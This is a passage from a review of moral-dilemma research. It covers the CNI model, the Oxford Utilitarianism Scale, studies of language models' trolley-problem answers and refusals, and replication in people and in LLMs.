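Labeling answers to these dilemmas "utilitarian" or "deontological" has some basis among philosophers. In *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?*, Conway describes a survey of 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Self-described consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences alone, accepted sacrificial harm more often than deontologists did. But Conway calls it a non sequitur to conclude that anyone who accepts the sacrifice must be a utilitarian, because other people may give the same answer for different reasons.

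Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this objection in 2015. That year he and his colleagues also reported that people's acceptance of the sacrifice tracked egoistic attitudes but not impartial concern for others. In his commentary on Conway, Kahane explains why this is unsurprising. Utilitarianism permits some harmful acts that other theories forbid, but it also demands a great deal, such as giving most of one's income to distant people in need. A trolley case tests only whether a respondent accepts the harmful act, which someone who cares little about strangers may readily do while rejecting utilitarianism's demands.

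Bartels and Pizarro reported in 2011 that people with more antisocial traits, such as those of psychopathy, accepted sacrificial harm more often. If acceptance measured concern for the general good, this finding would imply that callous people have more of that concern than most people do.

Conway replies that a choice that saves the most lives agrees with utilitarianism even if the person who makes it has bad motives, just as a house is still a house whatever the buyer's reasons for choosing it. This is a fair defence of using "utilitarian" to describe the answer. But a researcher who calls a *respondent* utilitarian usually wants to predict what it would do elsewhere, and that prediction depends on its reasons. An impartial respondent and a callous one may both close Gate 4 to save five workers. If closing it would drown one worker and save only some pumps, the impartial one should refuse,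 while the callous one might not.

In 2018, Kahane and colleagues built the distinction into a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern *impartial beneficence*, for instance that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could help others a great deal. The other four concern *instrumental harm*, for instance that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall.

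*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave the scale to 15 language models, using six versions of the instructions ten times each. The 282 people in Kahane's original sample averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence and 3.31 on instrumental harm. Ten models scored significantly higher than people on beneficence, and nine scored significantly lower on harm. Gemini Pro 1.0 averaged 5.82 on beneficence and 1.65 on harm. A model with those attitudes would presumably refuse to push the man off the footbridge. A researcher would then record it as non-utilitarian, although it endorses the utilitarian duty to help strangers more strongly than most people do.

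The pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-4 scored about as high as people on beneficence, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower, so the high scores came mostly from smaller models. All 15 models are now old. But scores on the two halves of the scale clearly diverged, and a single sacrificial dilemma measures at most one half.

### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Psychologists who wanted to keep using dilemmas looked for a way to separate the reasons behind an answer. In 2013, Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a technique called process dissociation, which compares the standard dilemma with a version in which the same harmful act does more harm than good. People high in psychopathy objected less to causing harm, but they were also less responsive to outcomes. People who care deeply about being moral scored high on both tendencies. Most of these findings disappeared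 in standard dilemmas, because the two tendencies favor opposite answers there.

The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, goes further by also changing what the norm requires. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, explain that each basic story has four versions. The storm tunnel could have these:

- *Harmful act, worth its cost:* closing Gate 4 drowns one worker and saves five.
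- *Harmful act, not worth its cost:* closing Gate 4 drowns one worker and saves only some pumps.
- *Protective act, worth its cost:* another operator is about to drown the worker to save the pumps, and you can stop him.
- *Protective act, not worth its cost:* another operator is about to drown the worker to save the five, and you can stop him.

In the model, consequences determine the response with probability C. If they do not, the moral norm (do not kill, or protect a person from being killed) determines it with probability N. If neither does, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The probabilities of acting in the four versions, in the same order, are

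P₁ = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P₂ = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P₃ = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P₄ = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

C is P₁ − P₂, the amount by which acceptance drops when the harmful act no longer does more good than harm. N then follows from P₄ − P₂ = (1 − C)N. The table shows three imaginary respondents who all close the gate in 60 per cent of runs of the standard dilemma.

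| Respondent | Harmful, worth it | Harmful, not worth it | Protective, worth it | Protective, not worth it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to lives and norms (C = 0.6, N = 1) | 60% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Ignores both, leans towards acting (C = 0, N = 0, I = 0.4) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ignores the numbers, sometimes follows the norm (C = 0, N = 0.25, I = 0.2) | 60% | 60% | 85% | 85% |

Two of the three would drown a worker to save the pumps as readily as to save five lives, and only the protective versions distinguish those two from each other. A researcher who used only the standard dilemma would call all three equally utilitarian.

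The model also accounts for the finding about psychopathy. In one of the 2017 studies, participants with low psychopathy scores had C = 0.27, N = 0.36 and I = 0.59, while those with high scores had C = 0.13, N = 0.00 and I = 0.53. With these values, the first formula predicts that the low scorers accept the sacrifice in 46 per cent of cases and the high scorers in 54 per cent. The high scorers look more utilitarian even though consequences have less than half as much influence on their answers. Another study in the series also found a lower N among high scorers, but the difference in C was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.096).

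Two further experiments compared participants' moral judgments of an act with what they said they would do. When the question was about what they would do, the I parameter rose from 0.48 to 0.61 in one experiment and from 0.44 to 0.58 in the other, while C barely changed. People were therefore more inclined to do nothing when asked about their own action, and a researcher who infers actions only from judgments of acceptability will miss this.

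### Disputes over the CNI model

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, deny that a preference for inaction is separate from deontology. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and anyone who follows it will tend to do nothing when acting would hurt somebody. Gawronski and colleagues largely concede the point, accepting that the I parameter may reflect a moral aversion to causing harm as well as a general bias towards inaction, and that their parameter names could mislead. They still keep the N and I parameters separate because the two predict different choices when a norm requires action. Someone guided by the norm stops the other operator, while someone who avoids acting lets him proceed.

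Baron and Goodwin also doubt that a researcher can reverse a norm without weakening it. In one CNI story, a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs, and in the reversed version the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so. Most people think the duty not to kill is much stronger than the duty to stop someone else from killing. Overruling a colleague may also provoke retaliation or undermine the chain of command, and the colleague may know something the surgeon does not. Gawronski and colleagues answer that, as long as the same life is at stake in both versions, a difference in the strength of the norms is a finding and does not invalidate the CNI model.

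The most damaging objection is that participants often disagree with the researchers about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. In a story about a kidnapped journalist, the researchers assumed that a norm requires the government to approve a ransom, because this would save his life. When Baron and Goodwin asked participants which rules applied to such stories, many gave answers that conflicted with the researchers' assumptions. Gawronski and colleagues reply that people can act in line with a norm without thinking of it, and point out that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. But when they reanalysed each story, they found that the norm in the kidnapping story made no significant difference to the answers in six of eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They now advise researchers to drop this story, although leaving it out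 changed the significance of only one of their 24 comparisons.

In a second paper, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) point out that a good fit does not guarantee that the parameters mean what their names suggest. In their example, respondents choose between two cancer screening tests for a health plan. One test can go to all the members and would save 1,000 lives, while the other can go to only half of them but would save 1,100. Suppose half the respondents choose equality, half choose the extra lives, and nobody gives a "perverse" answer, one that goes against both considerations when they agree. Then C is 0.5 and N is 1, so a preference for inaction or action never determines an answer, and nobody can estimate I. All three parameters can be estimated only if some answers are perverse, and Baron and Goodwin think most such answers come from people who read the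 story differently.

The storm tunnel shows how this could distort a result. Suppose a group closes the gate 50 per cent of the time when this saves five workers. If nobody closes it to save the pumps, C is 0.5. If 20 per cent do, because they assume that the city would flood without the pumps, C falls to 0.3. C would then be lower because some participants thought of a consequence that the researcher overlooked, even though nobody had become less concerned about consequences.

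The size of a parameter therefore needs to be interpreted cautiously, especially when comparing groups that may interpret the stories differently. Despite the criticism, there is still a reason to include a version in which the harm is pointless. If a respondent accepts a killing equally often whether it saves five people or almost nothing, then accepting it to save five is poor evidence that the respondent weighs lives.

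### Counting "yes" as utilitarian

Language models have no known counterpart to a psychopathy score, and nobody has shown that callousness makes them accept a sacrifice. A standard dilemma cannot rule out other explanations, such as a tendency to answer "yes" or to prefer whichever option involves doing something.

In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), Ding, Jiang and colleagues gave 14 models 27 scenarios from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a collection on which the public has cast millions of votes. The prompt cast the model as an ethics expert and told it to answer "Yes" to pull the lever or "No" to refrain, and to explain its answer. In nine of the ten conditions, the prompt also named an outlook to follow, such as utilitarianism or loyalty to one's family. This produced 3,780 answers.

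Ding and colleagues say in the main text that a high rate of "yes" answers may reflect utilitarian leanings or assertiveness, but in the appendix they label the same rate "utilitarian preference". The scenarios do not support that label. In the original case, pulling the lever kills one person to save five, but in others it destroys the *Mona Lisa* or the player's life savings. A deontologist can sacrifice a painting to save five people without breaking any rule against killing.

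The results also make little sense under that label. When the prompt named no philosophy, the models pulled the lever in 66 per cent of cases. Instructions to follow deontology reduced this only to 63 per cent. Instructions to follow virtue ethics, a theory centred on good character, raised it to 80 per cent, almost as high as the 82 per cent under utilitarianism. The rate was 31 per cent under family loyalty. These figures show how strongly one phrase in a prompt can change a model's choices, but they are much weaker evidence of which theory best describes the model when the phrase is absent.

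The models' explanations give another reason for doubt, because some of them contradicted the answer. The rate was highest under deontology, at 14 per cent. For example, a model might state that one must never harm the innocent and then pull the lever.

### Fitting the CNI model to language models

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, used dilemmas that vary both norms and consequences. They took 12 realistic stories from psychology, each in the four CNI versions, and asked three open models whether they accepted the proposed action. Each model answered all 48 dilemmas ten times at temperature zero. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model accepted the action when the prompt did not say that others would see its decision.

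| Model | Harmful, worth it | Harmful, not worth it | Protective, worth it | Protective, not worth it | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.2 | 8.3 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the standard type of dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the harmful act two times in three, so the usual scoring would rank it as the most utilitarian model in the group. But it accepted the act nearly as often when the harms outweighed the benefits. It was also *more* willing to act protectively when doing so did more harm than good. The estimate of C is therefore zero, and a general tendency to accept the proposed action explains most of the result.

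The evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests. Ten repetitions at a temperature of zero add little information, and nearly every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of stories out of 12, so the difference between 66.7% and 58.3% is one story. Some of Wu and Deng's confidence intervals for Qwen do not contain their own estimates, probably because two intervals were swapped. Still, a model that mainly followed consequences should have accepted far more harmful acts in one version than in the other, and none of the three models did.

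Baron and Goodwin's objection also applies here, since a model may weigh a story's costs and benefits differently from the people who wrote it. Accepting an action also meant answering "yes", so the kind of yes–no bias that Cheung and colleagues and Huang measured could partly explain both DeepSeek-R1's low I and Qwen's I of 1.

More recent models also react only moderately to information about consequences. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares decisions on the same dilemmas with and without a description of each choice's consequences. Depending on the model, 73 to 97 per cent of decisions stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its decision in 84 of 100 dilemmas. The story may already make the consequences obvious, in which case a description that confirms them gives the model no reason to change its decision, so these results do not establish a low C. Estimating C requires versions of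 the dilemmas in which the consequences favour the other choice.

Researchers have also used process dissociation to study chatbots' users rather than the chatbots themselves. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), researchers built a deontological and a utilitarian chatbot on GPT-4o and used 20 dilemmas to measure how people's moral inclinations changed.

### The reasons a model gives

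Researchers can also try to learn what a language model's choice means by asking the model to explain it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied such explanations in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. They told the models either to reason step by step and then choose, or to choose and then give their reasons. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

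The researchers used two measures. The first is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. The second, for dilemmas with groups of unequal size, runs from 0 if the model always saves the smaller group to 1 if it always saves the larger.

| Order | Consequentialist minus deontological reasons | Saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Choice first, reasons after | 0.230 | 0.641 |
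| Reasons first, choice after | 0.052 | 0.792 |

When the models reasoned before choosing, their stated reasons became less consequentialist, but they saved more people. If the choices and the stated reasons revealed the same underlying theory, they should have shifted in the same direction. Samway and colleagues write that step-by-step reasoning tends to favour deontological principles, but their overall average of 0.052 is slightly on the consequentialist side, so it supports only a shift towards deontology.

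The categories are part of the explanation. Samway and colleagues classify "egalitarianism" as deontological, yet models that appealed to it more often also tended to save the larger group. This is coherent, since someone who thinks all lives have equal value has a good reason to save five rather than one. Expected contribution to society counts as a consequentialist reason but can favour saving one doctor over five criminals. So the labels have the same weakness when applied to reasons as when applied to choices.

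The balance also depended on the dilemmas. Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. When the groups are equal, as in a choice between one girl and one elderly woman, a model can't appeal to the number of lives. A researcher can therefore make the same model look more consequentialist by including more dilemmas with unequal groups.

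Reasons that models gave before choosing correlated more strongly with how often they saved the larger group than reasons they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues infer that reasoning given beforehand reflects more faithfully how a model decides, and that later explanations may mainly justify a choice already made. They acknowledge that the correlations do not establish this, and that models do not always base their answers on the reasoning they write out. Asking for reasons first also changed the choices, so the reasoning cannot explain what a model would have chosen without it. The study's six reasoning models, which deliberate without being told to, saved more people and gave more consequentialist reasons than comparable ordinary models, though whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian in general is disputed.

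Another possible check is to ask a model which principles it holds and see whether its judgments of cases follow them. Nunes and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, using one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another with short descriptions of wrongdoing, both based on the same moral concerns. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by the research group MINT, the models answered each questionnaire about as consistently as people do. But their abstract values explained only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their judgments of cases, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people.

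Nunes and colleagues asked in their title whether the models were "moral hypocrites", a harsh term for models whose answers to two questionnaires were only weakly correlated. Even among people, the values they endorsed left most of the variation in their moral judgements unexplained. The strength of a correlation also depends on how much the respondents differ from one another. People hold quite different values, whereas repeated answers from one model may differ mostly by chance. Chance variation in one questionnaire will not predict chance variation in another, so the correlation could be weak even if the model applied its principles faithfully.

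## Replication in people and in language models

Whatever a dilemma measures, other researchers should get the same result when they repeat the study. Many well-known findings in psychology have failed this test. Findings in experimental philosophy have done considerably better, although some critics expected them to do even worse than psychology's because experimental philosophers took most of their methods from that field.

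### Forty vignette studies repeated

*Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018) describes the X-Phi Replicability Project, in which 20 teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. For nearly every year, the project included the most cited paper and two others chosen at random. Random selection mattered because researchers tend to repeat results they doubt. Only 57 of the 99 earlier replication attempts collected on a web page had succeeded, and comparisons between cultures or between men and women were heavily over-represented in that collection.

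The teams carried out direct replications, which means they followed the original materials and procedures as closely as they could. If a team changes the design and finds nothing, defenders of the original result can blame the change. The teams also registered their plans in advance and aimed for samples large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The median sample rose from 85 in the original studies to 183 in the replications.

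No single definition of success is satisfactory, so Cova and colleagues used three.

| Criterion | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The team judged that it had reproduced the result | 31 of 40 | 77.5% |
| The effect was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05) and in the original direction | 29 of 37 | 78.4% |
| The original effect was no larger than the new study's 95 per cent interval allowed | 24 of 34 | 70.6% |

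The second row leaves out three studies that had originally reported no effect, and the third covers only studies whose effect sizes the teams could compare. (For the null results in that row, the original effect had to lie inside the interval.)

A comparable project in psychology, published in 2015, had success rates of 36.1 to 47.4 per cent, depending on the measure. Cova and colleagues estimated from its figures for cognitive and social psychology that one might have expected about 35 per cent of experimental philosophy studies to replicate. The true gap between the fields may be smaller than these numbers suggest. According to Replication Index, a blog about replicability, the psychology project drew on one year of three journals and mostly on social psychology, so its estimate may be too low for psychology as a whole.

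Even so, the result counts in favour of the vignette method. The project reproduced Knobe's study of the company head who harms or helps the environment and the first study in Nichols and Knobe's 2007 paper on determinism, but not a study from Nahmias and colleagues' 2006 paper on free will. One failed attempt does not refute a finding, however. The project also failed to reproduce Machery and colleagues' 2004 comparison of American and Chinese participants, which other researchers have reproduced several times.

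An effect can also replicate but turn out to be much smaller than first reported. Nichols and Knobe reported that the share of people willing to hold someone responsible in a determined universe rose from 23 to 64 per cent when the act was one that provokes strong emotion. A later analysis of several replications found that the effect was statistically significant but explained only 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. That is too little to support the theory that Nichols and Knobe had built on the effect.

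An experiment can replicate every time and still measure the wrong thing. If one group of students finds the footbridge case funny and implausible, the next group probably will too. The difference between responses to the footbridge and switch cases will then reappear, including any part of it caused by disbelief.

### Which results came back

Cova and colleagues sorted the studies by what the original researchers had varied. In content-based studies, the researchers changed the vignette or task itself, as Knobe did when he replaced harm with help. In context-based studies, they kept the content the same and changed the circumstances or presentation, for example by giving participants a distracting task. In demographic studies, they compared different kinds of people. Cova and colleagues then sorted 99 studies from the psychology project in the same way.

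| What the researchers varied | Experimental philosophy | Psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 90.3% (28 of 31) | 64.5% |
| Context | 25% (1 of 4) | 20.5% |
| Kind of participant | 25% (1 of 4) | 31.3% |

Content-based studies made up 31 of the 40 in the philosophy project but only 34 of the 99 in the psychology project. If the psychology project had had the same mix, and each type of study had replicated at the rate it did in psychology, about 57 per cent of its studies would have replicated instead of about 38. The mix therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap between the two projects' replication rates.

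The other explanations are harder to test. Effects seem to be larger in experimental philosophy than in psychology, with an average correlation of 0.33 in the repeated studies compared with 0.20. Most of the studies are also simple, cheap surveys, so a researcher who doubts a result can repeat the survey before publishing, and has less reason to search disappointing data for a positive finding. Despite the low cost, the original studies did not use large samples, and had on average only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a modest effect (*r* = 0.2).

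Cova and colleagues also suggest that experimental philosophers have a healthier research culture, one that is more open and more tolerant of null results. As indirect evidence, they note that few of the original *p*-values lay just below 0.05, where they tend to cluster if researchers keep reanalysing their data until something is significant. But *Reporting in Experimental Philosophy*, a survey of 134 articles published between 2013 and 2016, found that only 53 per cent reported an effect size and only 1 per cent considered in advance how large a sample the study needed.

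The successful replications of content-based studies mostly concern differences between versions of a vignette. They are much less informative about absolute levels, such as the percentage of people who would push the man, because those levels may depend on wording that the replication teams deliberately left unchanged.

Studies of context replicated less well than the table suggests. The only one that replicated had reported no effect. The three that had reported an effect, all about moral judgment, failed to replicate. One had presented the same vignette in the first or third person. Another, by Greene and colleagues in 2008, had reported that a distracting mental task interferes with utilitarian judgments. The team that repeated it departed from the original procedure, which makes this failure less informative. In the third, by Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), participants had given more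 utilitarian answers to dilemmas after working through puzzles designed to make them reflect. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports that a second attempt to reproduce this result also failed.

Context may still influence moral judgment despite the three failed replications. Scenario order is part of the context, and several teams have found that people approve less of turning the trolley after judging the footbridge case. Two of the failed replications concern the idea that careful thought makes people more utilitarian, which researchers have since tested in language models.

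### How often one person's answer changes

A group's overall result can stay the same even if its members change their answers. If 20 people switch from "yes" to "no" between two surveys and 20 others switch from "no" to "yes", the totals don't change. A study of one language model has no group, so a closer human comparison is one person answering the same dilemma twice.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with "Neither" at 4. The second time, the researchers changed only the characters' names, to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

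On average, 49 per cent of ratings of a dilemma changed, and 14 per cent reversed, moving from one side of the midpoint to the other. The reversal rate was 20 per cent for a case in which pressing a switch diverts poisonous gas from five workers to one, 10 per cent for the footbridge case, and lowest, at 8 per cent, for a case in which a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs. Reversals were spread across participants, 54 per cent of whom reversed their judgment of at least one dilemma.

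The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. If that is treated as a reliability coefficient, a rating of one dilemma could correlate with any other measure at no more than √0.66, or about 0.81. That is tolerable for research on large groups. It is a bigger problem when researchers classify individuals as utilitarians or deontologists from one dilemma, as they commonly do, because about one participant in seven would get the opposite label a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider that level of error unacceptable.

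Good reasons, which would justify a change of mind, seem to explain few of these changes. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had changed an answer before were more likely to change it again, whereas someone persuaded by an argument should mostly keep the new view. Participants who reported changing their minds after thinking about the stories or discussing them accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings. Open-mindedness scores did not predict who would change their ratings.

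Much of the instability may be ordinary measurement error. Someone with a fixed but moderate view may tick 3 one week and 5 the next. A result in Rehren's master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), fits this explanation. Shifts between the first two sessions predicted shifts in the opposite direction between the second and third, with a slope of −0.39. If everyone had a fixed view and all the variation were random error, the expected slope would be −0.5, because an unusually high second rating raises the first shift and lowers the next.

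Rehren compared sacrificial dilemmas with two questionnaires that ask people to agree or disagree with general moral statements, and found the answers about equally stable. In one set of questionnaire data, between 10 and 20 per cent of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale, depending on the topic and the interval, although the sessions were one to two and a half years apart. The low stability of dilemma answers is therefore not an objection to dilemmas in particular, but it limits what a researcher can conclude from one person's answer to a single dilemma.

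Most experiments on wording give each version of a vignette to a different group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs alone cannot show how far a change of wording moves people's judgments. Suppose approval is 60 per cent in the group that reads the original wording and 50 per cent in the group that reads the new one. The new wording might change one person in ten from "yes" to "no" and leave everyone else's answer the same, or it might change 35 per cent of people from "yes" to "no" and 25 per cent from "no" to "yes".

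### A utilitarian turn in ChatGPT?

Studies of ChatGPT's moral advice show why replication with language models is harder than it sounds, even though anyone can send the same text to the same model a thousand times.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, described the chatbot as a highly inconsistent moral advisor. They also found that its advice influenced users more than they realized. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, compared two OpenAI models on the switch and footbridge cases. They found that o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, gave decisively more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not. They suggested that models might become more utilitarian as their logical abilities improve.

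The suggestion resembles Greene's view that people who deliberate are more utilitarian. Failed replications of reflection and distraction effects in people weaken that analogy, but language models may respond differently.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated and extended the study by Pfeffer and colleagues. The original prompt for the switch case told the model that it knew the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" The model had to answer only "Yes" or "No" and give the number of people who would die. Himmelreich sent this prompt and its footbridge counterpart 1,000 times each to two ordinary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. He used the same dated version of GPT-4o as the original study, but OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he treated o3-mini as its closest successor.

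On this prompt, the reasoning models again answered "yes" more often than GPT-4o in both cases, but the exact figures differed. GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever in 30.3 per cent of replies, compared with 41.5 per cent in the original study. GPT-4o-mini, which Pfeffer and colleagues had not tested, answered "yes" 99 per cent of the time without reasoning.

Himmelreich then wrote three variants of each prompt and sent every version 100 times to every model. One variant reversed the answer options to "No or Yes", another described the scenario instead of naming it, and the third replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to". The table gives the percentage of "yes" replies, which endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

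| Case and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch: o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge: o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

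When Himmelreich described the scenario in the switch case or asked whether the action was permissible, GPT-4o said "yes" in 99 or 100 per cent of replies, as often as the reasoning models. This removed the difference between the models on which the supposed utilitarian turn depended.

The footbridge result partly replicated. When the prompt described the case, the two reasoning models endorsed pushing the man in 71 and 43 per cent of replies, while neither of the ordinary models ever did. But on the question about permissibility, GPT-4o-mini had the highest figure, 92 per cent. Himmelreich is unsure how to interpret this model's answers, because it also answered "yes" in the switch case when he reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". It may have a strong tendency to answer "yes" to some questions.

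The comparison also includes only two models that reason and two that don't, and these models differ in other ways too. A better test would switch reasoning on and off in one model, as Huang did for the bias towards answering "no".

### Refusals that look like moral views

GPT-4o's low rate of "yes" on the original switch prompt mostly reflects a lack of clear answers rather than a reluctance to sacrifice one person. Of its 100 replies, 14 were "yes", 17 were "no", 21 were refusals, and 48 engaged with the question without giving a clear answer. Many of those 48 began like a refusal and then discussed the dilemma at length.

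GPT-4o answers "yes" in 14 per cent of all replies, or in 45 per cent if unclear replies and refusals are discarded. It seems to oppose pulling the lever on the first count and to be almost evenly divided on the second. Neither figure would lead anyone to expect 100 per cent on a description of the same case.

Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the fact that the question asked for advice. A model trained to be careful with personal advice might well hesitate when a user asks "Should I pull the lever?" But by his description, the variant that set out the scenario changed only the opening and still asked for advice, and GPT-4o answered "yes" every time. So the request for advice cannot have caused the refusals by itself. They seem to have depended on the prompt both asking for advice and naming the dilemma without describing it.

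He also calls the variants semantically equivalent, which is doubtful for the last one. Someone may think it permissible to turn the trolley without thinking that anyone ought to. Thomson claimed only that you *may* throw the switch. A model could therefore answer "yes" about permissibility and "no" to "Should I?" without contradicting itself. The variant with the description is better evidence that GPT-4o's original answers were an artefact, because it doesn't change the moral question.

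Refusals also distort the footbridge results. On the original prompt, o3-mini refused 86 times in 100 and o3 refused 55 times. Reversing the answer options cut these figures to 52 and 28, and most of the lost refusals became "no". The rate of "yes" hardly changed, so counting only "yes" answers would have hidden this shift. It would also have made o3-mini's 2 per cent "yes" rate look like a firm objection to pushing the man, though o3-mini endorsed the push in 71 per cent of replies once the prompt described the case.

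Himmelreich concludes that refusals are no evidence of a model's underlying moral stance. This is right for GPT-4o in the switch case, where changing the format removed the refusals. But if a model declined to tell a user to kill someone however the question was worded, the refusal might be more significant, because it would be a regular feature of the model's behaviour, whether or not one calls it a moral view.

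All four models answered "yes" more often in the switch case than in the footbridge case under all four wordings, but the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini on permissibility to 100 for GPT-4o on the described cases. The consistent direction resembles the results with people, where effects of changing a vignette's content usually replicate. Refusals explain some of the gap on the original prompt, but little of GPT-4o's gap on the described cases, where the replies were unanimous or nearly so.

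GPT-4o accepted turning the trolley and rejected pushing the man, as most people do. This contrast also casts doubt on Himmelreich's suggestion that the models have a "utilitarian default", which he describes as unresponsive to the features of the case. A model that sacrifices one person in the first case and never in the second is responding to some feature of the cases, or at least of the texts that describe them. Kahane's doubts about calling any such answer utilitarian are a separate objection.

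### The same model nine days later

Himmelreich collected the first set of replies on 5 March 2026 and the second on 14 March. Both sets included the original switch prompt, sent to the same dated version of GPT-4o with the same settings, but the rate of "yes" replies fell from 30.3 to 14 per cent.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 1,000 replies, the 95 per cent interval around the first figure runs from about 27 to 33 per cent, and with 100 replies, the interval around the second runs from about 8 to 22 per cent. The rate was also stable within each session. Himmelreich thinks that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or some other part of the system that delivers the model's replies. The company can change those parts without changing the version name, which identifies only the trained model. OpenAI's replies include a code that identifies the configuration that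 produced them, but Himmelreich did not record it, so the cause remains unknown.

The earlier figure of 41.5 per cent came from the same version as well. One can use the three results for a rough estimate of how little a large number of calls achieves. Suppose the model's underlying rate of "yes" varies between occasions with a standard deviation of τ. If a researcher makes *n* calls on each of *S* occasions, the standard error of the average is

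√( τ²/*S* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*S* × *n*) )

where *p* is the typical rate. The three results have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 calls on a single occasion and *p* at 0.3, the error from sampling is about 1.4 points, while the error from the choice of occasion is about 14. A million calls on that day would still leave it at 14. Spreading 1,000 calls over ten occasions would reduce the total error to about 5 points at no extra cost.

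Three occasions are too few to estimate τ well. The formula also assumes that the rate varies at random, but the recorded rates fell each time. If the company is steadily changing the system, no long-run average exists, and a researcher can report only what the model did on the dates it was tested.

People's answers also vary from week to week, but one participant's random change of mind is independent of another's, so in a large group the changes mostly cancel out. A change in OpenAI's system can affect every reply at once, in which case the effects don't cancel out. It would be as if all the participants in a survey had become more cautious overnight for the same undisclosed reason.

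### What a thousand replies represent

The usual statistical tests assume independent observations. Separate calls to a model can meet this assumption if the claim covers only one model, one prompt and one state of the system.

Most claims are about more than the particular models tested. When Cova and colleagues repeated a study with 183 new participants, those people differed in upbringing, reading habits and moral views, so an effect that appeared again probably did not depend on the peculiarities of a few individuals. Lin warned that a thousand replies from one model are not equivalent to a thousand participants. Learning about reasoning models in general requires testing many of them, and Himmelreich had two, both from the same company. The 8,000 replies he collected to the original prompts are therefore a very precise study of four respondents.

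The number of prompts similarly limits the conclusion. The test of four wordings used only 100 calls per cell, yet it found differences of up to 86 points in GPT-4o's answers to the switch case. Another 900 calls on the original wording would not have revealed them. Himmelreich's own variants are also few, and unlike Cova's teams, he did not register his plan in advance. Another researcher might choose three other rewordings and find a different spread.

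Outside researchers can no longer replicate the first study directly, because OpenAI has retired o1-mini. Psychologists can rarely retest their original participants either, but they can recruit new ones from much the same population. The first study was about a single model, and testing a successor shows whether the finding generalises to another one. If it does not, nobody can tell whether the first result was wrong or the new model is different. This limits how well Himmelreich's results for o3-mini can check the claim about o1-mini.

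Results from models with published weights are easier to replicate, since researchers can store a copy of the model and run it on their own machines. Oh and Demberg could test Takemoto's results on Llama 2 7B because the model was still available. They first reproduced the results with the original labels, so the reversal under new labels was unlikely to come from a change in the model.

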